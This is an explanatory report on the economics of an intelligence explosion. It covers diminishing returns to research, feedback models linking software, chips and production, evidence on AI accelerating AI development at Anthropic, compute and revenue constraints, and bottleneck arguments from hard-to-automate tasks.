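β_S measures diminishing returns to research. To keep growth steady, research effort (R) must rise by β_S% for every 1% improvement in S. With a fixed human workforce, growth slows whenever β_S is positive. If AI does all the research, R rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(1−β_S).

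Suppose β_S is 2. When S doubles, the number of AI researchers doubles, but sustaining the old growth rate takes four times the effort, so the growth rate halves. If β_S is 0.5, sustaining the old rate takes only 1.4 times the effort, so the growth rate rises by 41%. Full automation leads to an explosion only if β_S is below 1. If AI does only a share f_S of the research and the number of people stays fixed, then in the usual version of the model an explosion occurs only if f_S/β_S exceeds 1.

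### How fast ideas get harder to find

The standard evidence on diminishing returns comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper divided the growth of many technologies by the number of researchers working on them, and found that growth per researcher was falling sharply nearly everywhere. The best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Sustaining it takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

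Chips have also improved quickly. Doubling every two years is growth of 35% a year, as the American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020) notes. An 18-fold increase in researchers over about four decades is growth of roughly 7% a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives a very low β of 0.2 for chips, compared with about 3.1 for the economy as a whole by the same method.

| Field | β | Research effort needed after a tenfold improvement, to keep the same growth rate |
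|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.2 | 1.6 times as much |
| AI software (a round middle value) | 1 | 10 times as much |
| Whole economy | 3.1 | about 1,300 times as much |

The value for software, β_S, is much harder to estimate. Many studies report its inverse, which they call the returns to research effort, or r, so an explosion requires r to be greater than 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1, one as low as 0.38. Ho and Whitfill had to approximate research effort by the number of people publishing papers in each area, and the result depends on where they drew the area's boundaries.

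Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out biases in both directions in these estimates of r in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Computing power grew rapidly during the years the estimates cover, and some software advances, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, pay off mainly at large scale. Estimates that credit software with those gains make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which makes r too low.

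Using the averages of those estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation would make software progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The calculation starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months and shortens each doubling by about a quarter. But the averages imply that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Growth models normally assume a factor of two at most, because researchers duplicate each other's work. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes almost two years if the factor is two, and more than three and a half years if it is 1.4. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on how well many researchers can work in parallel.

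A newer estimate is almost exactly at the threshold. Tadepalli (2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*) objects that standard models treat a large enough crowd of weak researchers as equal to one brilliant researcher. On that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students could replace the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency (how much research AI does per unit of computing) from capability (which research tasks it can do), and finds that both have to improve fast enough.

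Efficiency looks like the tighter constraint, with an r of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). When Tadepalli repeated the calculation many times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, 49% of the runs ended in a software explosion. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress did, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Existing measurements of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about that one input.

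An r only slightly above 1 might not matter much in practice. If r were 1.1 and doubling the number of researchers doubled the pace of progress, software efficiency would have to double roughly 37 times, a hundred-billionfold improvement, before progress became ten times faster. Software could easily reach its physical limits first.

### Adding chips and money

Software research does not have to carry the whole loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which progress in one field speeds up research in others. Better chips run more AI researchers, who improve software as well as chips, and better software makes each chip go further. With these two fields alone, growth accelerates if

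f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H > 1

where f_H is the share of chip research that AI does and β_H measures diminishing returns in that research (H stands for hardware). Neither field has to pass the test alone. If AI did 60% of software research and 10% of chip research, with a β_S of 1 and a β_H of 0.2, the sum would be 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.

The full model adds an economic loop, in which AI raises output and part of the output buys more chips. The condition becomes

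f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Here f_Y is AI's share of the work of producing goods and services, and f_A is its share of research on all other technology. The parameter β_A measures diminishing returns in that research. Capital's share of income is α, so labour's share is 1−α, which is about 0.6.

The terms come from the effects of a 1 per cent rise in total AI labour. Chip research effort rises by f_H per cent, which eventually makes chips f_H/β_H per cent better than they would have been. Software likewise improves by f_S/β_S per cent. Once the stock of other equipment has caught up, output rises by f_Y per cent because AI does more of the production work. Other technology improves by f_A/β_A per cent, and output rises by more than that because part of the extra output goes into new capital, which raises output again. This is why the last term contains 1−α.

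AI labour is the product of software efficiency, the computing power that a dollar buys, and the number of dollars spent on chips, so the percentage gains from the four sources add together. If the original 1% increase in AI labour leads to gains that total more than 1%, growth accelerates, just as an epidemic spreads when each patient infects more than one other person.

The table works this out with β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2, β_A = 3.1 and a labour share of 0.6.

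| Contribution to the sum | AI does all the work | AI does 13% of each kind | AI does all software research and 5% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production (f_Y) | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Software research | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Chip research | 5.00 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Other research | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Total | 7.54 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

The threshold is therefore about 13% if AI does the same share of every kind of work. It is 17% if AI works only in software and chip research, and 20% if it works only in chip research. Fully automating software research alone gives a sum of exactly 1, which means steady growth, and any automation elsewhere then makes growth accelerate.

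These percentages are surprisingly low, but passing the threshold means only that growth will eventually speed up. Just above it, growth could accelerate too slowly for anyone to notice for decades. The condition also assumes that AI can make up for a shortage of human work more easily than may be possible in practice. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds with bottlenecks if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough.

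A simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress assumed full automation of software research and 5% automation in the other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years of AI taking over software research.

### How much depends on the chip figure

Chip research supplies two thirds of the total in the 13% case, so β_H matters a lot. There are at least three reasons to think 0.2 is too low.

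One reason to doubt the favourable figure for chips is that chipmakers use lasers, lenses and chemicals that other industries developed, and the figure doesn't count those industries' researchers. Trammell and Korinek accept it only if chipmakers didn't benefit from such outside research, which is hard to believe.

Another complication is that Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending. As Chan and colleagues point out, that includes spending on laboratory equipment, and adding AI researchers would not add equipment. If people's work accounted for half the effect of that spending and the equipment stayed fixed, β_H for labour alone would be 0.4.

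Computers have also done part of chip design for decades, and faster chips have improved the design tools. If that contribution counted as research effort, total effort would have grown faster than the number of researchers, and β_H would be even higher.

The next table repeats the calculation with other values. The last row shows the result if chip research were no easier than research in the economy as a whole.

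| β_H | Automation needed everywhere | In software and chip research only | In chip research only | Total in the simulated case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 17% | 20% | 1.33 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 29% | 40% | 1.20 |
| 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% | 1.13 |
| 3.1 | 35% | 76% | not possible | 1.09 |

The thresholds are no longer low when β_H is higher, especially for chip research alone. The simulated case stays above 1 in every row, but only because full automation of software research contributes 1 by itself. A higher β_H would weaken the acceleration, so six years would probably be too short.

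The software figure could also be wrong. At the bottom of Tadepalli's range, where r is 0.45, the simulated case adds up to only 0.78 and growth does not explode. For growth to explode, AI would have to do more than 8% of the work outside software research instead of 5%, or about 22% if β_H were also 1. An explosion is therefore still possible with quite pessimistic numbers, but only if AI does a substantial share of the work in factories and laboratories as well as in software.

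Even if 0.2 is right for the past, when engineers could keep shrinking transistors, it may not hold in the future, because they cannot shrink them below the size of a few atoms. The condition also has no term for the years it takes to build a chip factory, so it might be a long time before chips with better designs could run any new AI researchers.

### What an infinite result means

In mathematics, a point where a quantity becomes infinite is a singularity. A growth model that reaches one must stop being accurate by that date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on these models expects anything to actually become infinite. The claim is that growth could follow the steepening curve over a large range before something stops it.

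In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population, as *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, when the actual population was a little over 8 billion. It had described the past well because, for most of history, more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. It failed after 1960 because people chose to have fewer children as they grew richer. Growth in the number of chips and robots would not slow for that reason, though their owners might decide to build fewer of them.

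Ord also argues that real feedback loops are less likely to reach infinity in finite time than the equations suggest. In the equations, every improvement takes effect at once, but an AI company has to design, train and test one system before that system can help build the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. Unless it shrinks towards zero fast enough, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and output stays finite however much each generation improves on the last.

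Ord illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, speed reaches infinity after four years. But if every generation of chips takes at least three months, computers are 32 times as fast after four years and 512 times as fast after five, and their speed keeps growing 16-fold every year.

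A 512-fold increase in five years might be as disruptive as a singularity. Ord points out that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, for example if each generation takes three months but improves on the last by a growing factor. The simulation's six years is therefore best understood as a rough date by which growth would have run into limits that the model leaves out.

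### Automating production and automating research

Trammell and Korinek compare automating only production with automating only research. Automating production more reliably leads to fast growth. With f_Y at 100% and no automated research, the sum in Davidson and colleagues' condition is exactly 1, which gives the steady growth of the Y = AK economy. Human research is then enough to make growth accelerate. If the capital stock grows by 20% a year at first and human researchers make machines 2% more productive each year, then after 35 years it grows by 45% a year, with the same saving and wear as in the earlier examples.

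Natural resources weaken this result but don't cancel it. Owners of land, minerals and other resources receive less than 5% of income today. At a constant 5% share, Trammell and Korinek's formula implies that an economy with automated production would grow 20 times as fast as technology improves in the long run, compared with 1.5 times for an economy that still needs workers. If technology improved by 1% a year, the automated economy would grow by 20% a year and the other by 1.5%.

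Automating research could have a much smaller effect if people still do the production. General research contributes only 0.54 to the sum even when AI does all of it. Trammell and Korinek calculate that long-run growth per person would rise from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if population grew by 1% a year.

There would still be a burst of progress first. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. But diminishing returns limit what a one-time increase in researchers can achieve. With the economy-wide figure, a research workforce 100 times as large would eventually make productivity about 4.6 times as high as it would otherwise have been (100^(1/3)), which is a huge gain but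 not runaway growth. The most important result of the burst might be the invention of robots that could automate production.

AI might also be better at research than the average human researcher has been. As more people became researchers, their average ability probably fell, whereas a company can run any number of copies of its best AI model. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that correcting for this fall in ability raises the economy's returns to research from about 1/3 to 3/5. Using the higher figure in Davidson and colleagues' condition would raise the contribution of general research from 0.54 to about 1, so automating it would be just enough to keep growth steady.

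Extra researchers might instead add very little. The number of researchers has risen for more than a century, while growth in the leading economies has stayed roughly constant. This could be because research has become harder, or because only so many people can usefully work at once, for example when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. We can't tell which from the historical data. If the second explanation is right, a billion AI researchers might not make progress much faster than ten million.

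Competition could slow research too. A company profits from an invention only until somebody makes a better one, so if better ones arrived every week, few investors would fund the research. This applies less to a company that uses its inventions to improve its own AI, or to a government that wants the technology for reasons other than profit.

Trammell and Korinek's results are consistent with the low thresholds in the other paper, which Korinek also co-wrote. Those thresholds are lower mostly because of chips and software, where returns to research have diminished more slowly than in the rest of the economy. Trammell and Korinek also consider explosive growth possible if research in those two fields drives the feedback loop, and they expect it in most cases if machines take over both production and research.

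### Data as a by-product of work

An economy might accelerate without anyone doing research. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) describes an economy in which AI learns from the data that ordinary production generates, such as call transcripts, legal files and recordings of people at work. More data makes machines more productive, so they take over more tasks, and the extra production generates more data.

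With a fixed stock of machines, this loop is slow. Machines may take over some tasks quickly, but the share left to people then falls according to a power law. In a simple case, it might fall from 50% in year 10 to 25% in year 20 and 12.5% in year 40. Machines could do the last tasks, but people keep them because the limited supply of machines is more valuable elsewhere.

When people can also invest in more machines, output becomes infinite in finite time. More machines produce more data, and better data raises the return on building machines. In the equation Y = AK, this means that A rises with output instead of staying constant:

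A = Y^ω

where ω is some positive number. Farboodi and colleagues prove that the explosion happens even if additional data has steeply diminishing returns, which corresponds to a small ω. They also show that either process alone, accumulating data or accumulating machines, gives only finite growth.

How soon output becomes infinite depends on ω. With the same saving, wear and initial growth as before, it takes four and a half years if ω is 0.5, 40 years if ω is 0.1, and about 220 years if ω is 0.02. The proof shows that output becomes infinite in finite time, but not that this will happen soon, and nobody has measured ω for a whole economy.

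Two of the model's assumptions make the explosion easier to reach. The first is that machines can do every task from the start, however badly, so enough of them can always replace a person. The robots described earlier cannot yet do some jobs at all. The second is that data never loses its value, whereas recordings of people assembling this year's car may be of little use once the factory switches to a new car.

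## Is AI development already speeding itself up?

AI already speeds up its own development, but probably not yet strongly enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people and chips. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as before, and AI was probably the main reason. A rough test suggests that the research loop, in which AI helps build better AI, is a little over half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself, although some plausible inputs would put it over the threshold. Revenue strengthens the loop by paying for more computing power, but much of the money still comes from investors, who can change their minds.

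### How strong the feedback has to be

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress could keep getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. This is a stricter test than whether AI helps with research, because the effect of a one-time boost fades as ideas get harder to find.

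In the loop they study, better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Progress sustains itself if

r × u × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the return to research effort, as in the models of software research, and u is the percentage increase in research effort from each index point. The 6.5 means that a 1% improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points. If r is 1 and u is 15%, those 0.065 points raise research effort by about 1%, which produces another 1% improvement, just enough to keep the loop going.

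The value of r comes from two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, so a given level of capability takes about a third as much computing power as it did a year earlier. Staff numbers and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The 6.5 comes from comparing models' scores with the computing power used to train them. This assumes that better algorithms help in the same way as more chips. Nobody has measured u directly, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated the value it would need, which is 1/6.5, or about 15%.

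They estimate that the actual value is 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The gain would have had to be almost twelvefold to reach the threshold.

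The 9% could easily be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and labour is only one input to research. If labour accounted for half of research effort, a fourfold gain in it would double total effort, or add about 4% per point. Also, the survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points came from a different model. On the other hand, 9% is an average since early 2025, and each new point may now be worth more than the earlier ones.

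The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table shows the threshold under other estimates of that rate listed by Cunningham and colleagues, assuming the same growth in research effort. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training a model.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Research effort needed per index point |
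|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, largest models | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining (the value in the main calculation) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of training, newer estimate | 7% |

With the newest estimate, 9% would be enough. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and describe it as a first draft.

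### An outside look at Anthropic

METR has also tried to measure the speed-up. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

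METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident the cause is not faster growth in training computing power. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had said in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one indicator in the private version of that statement implied a factor of 1.97.

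AI progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score on the public index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change came roughly when companies began training models to reason at length. METR thinks causes other than AI also contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

The index may also exaggerate progress in ordinary work. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index's two top-ranked models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee on real tasks from its office.

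If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have raised researchers' output by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, because training computing power, the other source of progress, has not sped up. If people's work and experiments matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which brings Cotra's estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold increase.

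Even a twelvefold gain would not clearly pass Cunningham's test. Staff estimates of the gain tripled in about half a year, from fourfold to twelvefold. If Anthropic's models gained 15 index points in that time, twice the public trend, each point raised productivity by about 8%. That is close to the earlier 9%, and it still measures only people's work. The two surveys may not be comparable, but comparing them gives no evidence that each point now raises productivity by more.

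### Why more code is not the same as faster progress

Anthropic says Claude writes over 90% of its code, according to The Decoder. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the amount of code each engineer added per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But METR estimates that the models have improved only about twice as fast as before.

Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the working week writing code and AI makes that part instantaneous. The researcher can then finish at most 1.7 times as many projects, which would need 1.7 times as much code. Any code beyond that must be code that nobody would have bothered to write before, such as extra tests and small tools, or code that is just longer. Some of this extra code is useful, but on average it is worth less than the code people wrote when writing it took hours.

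The code figures are still informative. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if each line is as good and as concise as before, the eightfold increase implies that researchers' output more than doubled in every economic model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic itself thinks eightfold overstates the productivity gain.

How much research AI can do by itself matters more than how much code it writes. Globaia reports that METR found the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI cannot yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. But AI's research decisions are improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which compares Claude's decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision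 half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

A controlled trial would be better evidence than any of these figures, but trials have become hard to run. METR pays software developers to do some tasks with AI and others without it, and by early 2026 many refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who stayed were probably those AI helped least.

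### Choosing the right experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models decide which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it, a part of research that has little to do with writing code. It compared 20 AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model. The models and experts only described their experiments, and the same coding agent ran all of them on one chip, for up to 40 hours of computing time. A model scores 2 if it matches the result of the best human attempt in half the computing time.

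Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' cost $9,123. The leading models' scores have doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Scores can grow faster than quality because late improvements take many hours, so a model with a slightly better method can save a lot of computing time.

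Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no truly new component in any of them, but they found none in the experts' submissions either. The models might do worse in real research, where nobody supplies a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the scores of the two models they tested roughly halved, although a drop of that size on so few tasks could be due to chance.

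Better experiments have the same effect as more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues left this effect out of their test, but Jaffe and Sherburn included it. Scores on their benchmark have doubled with every 4.6 index points, which makes computing power for experiments about 15% more productive per point, almost exactly the threshold. In a laboratory with no human researchers, the loop would then sustain itself under most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only under the more favourable values, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that what works on one chip also works in experiments on thousands of chips.

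### Whether computing power limits research

A laboratory could have millions of AI researchers and still be short of chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily researchers' work can replace computing power. If it is above 1, more researchers can make up for a fixed supply of chips, for example by designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, the shortage of chips eventually stops research effort from growing.

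Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and companies bought far more of it per employee. That pattern gives an elasticity of 2.58, so chips would not be a bottleneck. But the largest models also grew, which made a full-scale experiment more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments near that scale a company could run, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

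The data are too weak to decide between the two, with only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, so the number of full-scale experiments never changes in the second calculation. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took the other 10%. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true one had been constant, but nobody knows whether it was.

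Some newer evidence comes from METR's visit, during which it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, Lorica reports. *TasteVal* also suggests that better judgement can save computing power, at least in small experiments. But AI researchers need chips for experiments, and chips that are running agents cannot run experiments at the same time. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

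### Revenue, chips and investors

AI companies need money to buy more computing power, and their revenue has grown fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. It had reached $47 billion by May 2026 and $65 billion by July, according to *Financial Times* figures relayed by Willison (2026). The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, which is about 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI's revenue has grown at almost the same rate.

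A shortage of chips can also hold back revenue. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, a pace that would multiply it by 81 in a year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought this could not last because there was not enough computing power to serve the customers. Between May and July, growth slowed to a pace of about sevenfold a year. Local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to an article in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

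Cunningham and colleagues include this money loop in their model but don't estimate its strength, though their formula allows a rough calculation. At 9% per index point, the research loop has 56% of the strength it needs. The money loop could supply the other 44% if each index point raised a company's budget by about 7% and its training computing power eventually grew in proportion to that budget. OpenAI's revenue rose by about 8% per index point over the past year, assuming the index kept to its trend of about 15 points a year. The two loops together could therefore already be strong enough. But some of that increase came from customers finding uses for abilities that AI already had, and competition for the same chips drives up their price.

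The calculation also treats revenue as the source of the budget, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that investors still finance most of AI laboratories' spending. The loop can therefore weaken while the technology is still improving.

When a company's share price falls by a quarter, it has to sell a third more shares to raise the same amount. Lenders who doubt future returns also charge more interest. Companies then order fewer chips, which delays the next models and the revenue from them, and slower revenue growth can confirm investors' doubts. The fall would take time to affect AI progress, because chips already ordered still arrive and existing customers still pay. A company that can buy its chips from its own income is less exposed to such a fall. Anthropic expected to make a profit in the third quarter of 2026, but it had also filed to sell shares to the public, so its plans still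 depended partly on what investors would pay.

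## Could the tasks that stay hard to automate hold growth down?

A few jobs that only people can do could hold back every loop described so far. Economists have a strong argument for expecting this. As long as some necessary work stays scarce, even unlimited amounts of the rest can raise output only so far. But their models also produce very fast growth if machines take over the remaining work quickly enough, so much of the disagreement is about how fast people's share of the work will shrink.

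### Why the remaining tasks matter more and more

Suppose an economy needs two kinds of work, and more of one only partly makes up for a shortage of the other. Machines do an amount X of the first kind, people do an amount Z of the second, and both start at 1. Output is

Y = 1 / ((1−φ)/X + φ/Z)

where φ is the share of spending that goes to the human tasks at the start. As X grows without limit, (1−φ)/X shrinks to nothing and Y approaches Z/φ. If Z stays at 1, output can rise at most 20-fold when φ is 5%, and only twofold when φ is 50%.

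| Automated work (X) | Output if φ = 5% | Share of spending on human tasks | Output if φ = 50% | Share of spending on human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 34% | 1.8 | 91% |
| 100 | 16.8 | 84% | 1.98 | 99% |
| Unlimited | 20 | 100% | 2 | 100% |

The rising share of spending on human tasks is an example of cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Barbers cut hair about as fast as they did a century ago, but their wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere, so haircuts become more expensive compared with factory goods. As productivity rises in most of an economy, a larger share of spending goes to the work where it hasn't risen.

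*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applied this idea to AI. In its model, machines keep taking over tasks, but those tasks also become cheap, so capital's share of income can stay well below 100% and growth can stay steady even when automation is nearly complete. The same effect can prevent runaway growth when AI automates research. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Benjamin Jones, another author of the 2019 paper, argued in 2025 that such bottlenecks could limit AI's effect on growth even when it automates research and development.

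Computers have followed this pattern so far. American growth stayed at about 2% a year even though a desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, according to Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Lighting is an older example. An hour of good reading light took three hours of work to pay for in the mid-19th century and under half a second by the late 20th. Diane Coyle, who gives these figures in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), adds that electricity generation is now about 2% of Britain's GDP. If AI succeeds, she expects its share of GDP to shrink in the same way.

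### Estimates from seventy years of automation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti quantify this argument, calling the scarce tasks weak links. The usual illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, so tasks replace each other less easily than in the equation above, where the elasticity is 0.5. If 0.3 is right, unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1%, because software is only about 2% of the economy. Unlimited amounts of all the cognitive work that people do, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise GDP by about 19%.

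The 0.3 is the average from a review of many studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. Some recent estimates lie between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits, because firms in the studies could also automate more tasks, which makes replacement look easier. They also point to the share of American business income that pays for computers, which rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share on it as its price collapsed. This is good evidence about the computers of the past 25 years, but weaker evidence about AI, which can take on tasks that those computers could not do.

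Past growth has depended heavily on moving more tasks to machines. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in the American private sector in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If that share had stayed at its 1950 level, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Machines have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs, so every task starts improving faster once machines take it over.

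These results depend on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and to judge how far firms had automated each one in different years. If firms automated tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, with automation speeding up research as well as production. If machines keep improving at the pace of the whole private sector, annual growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls in both cases to about 0.5% a year, the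 assumed rate at which people get better at their work.

Growth in the fast simulation is already higher than actual growth. It starts at 4.2% in 2020 and passes 6% by 2030, while American growth is still around 2%. The dates could be too early, since the model doesn't depend on specific calendar years. The results also change from draft to draft. An abstract that the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2026) posted in February put the advantage of machines at 5 or more percentage points a year, while the March draft puts it at 3 or more. By July the fastest case reached 13% growth in 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

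### Where the freed workers go

The ceilings of 20 and 2 assume that Z never changes. But Binder argues that people whose work was automated would move to the remaining tasks, so if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

Binder's figure is conservative because it assumes that output needs every task in fixed proportions. In the equation, moving everyone into the last 5% of the work raises Z from 1 to 20, which raises the ceiling on output from 20 to 400. With an elasticity of 0.3, the ceiling rises from 3.6 to 72. If automating cognitive work moved half the workforce into other jobs, and investors doubled the equipment in those jobs, output would rise about 2.4-fold instead of by 19%.

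For this to work, the people machines replace must be able and willing to do the remaining work. An accountant could learn to install wiring in a year or two, but few could become surgeons. The bottleneck must also be a shortage of people, because extra staff would not shorten waits for things like durability tests. When half the work stays with people instead of a twentieth, moving everyone into it raises the ceiling only from 2 to 4.

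Binder's argument is stronger against the one-off calculations than against the simulations. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, freed workers already move to the remaining tasks. Growth stays low in the slow case because machines take over only 1.7% of people's remaining tasks each year, at least initially.

### How fast automation would have to advance

In the growth model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, bottlenecks do not rule out an explosion if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's model gives a sense of how fast that is. As long as capital's share of income stays steady, income per person grows by roughly

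0.5% + 1.43 × x

where x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The 1.43 is 1/(1−0.3), from the elasticity. It is above 1 because the same number of people concentrate on fewer tasks.

| Remaining tasks automated per year | Time for people's share of tasks to halve | Growth per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (slow simulation) | 41 years | 3% |
| 4% (fast simulation) | 17 years | 6% |
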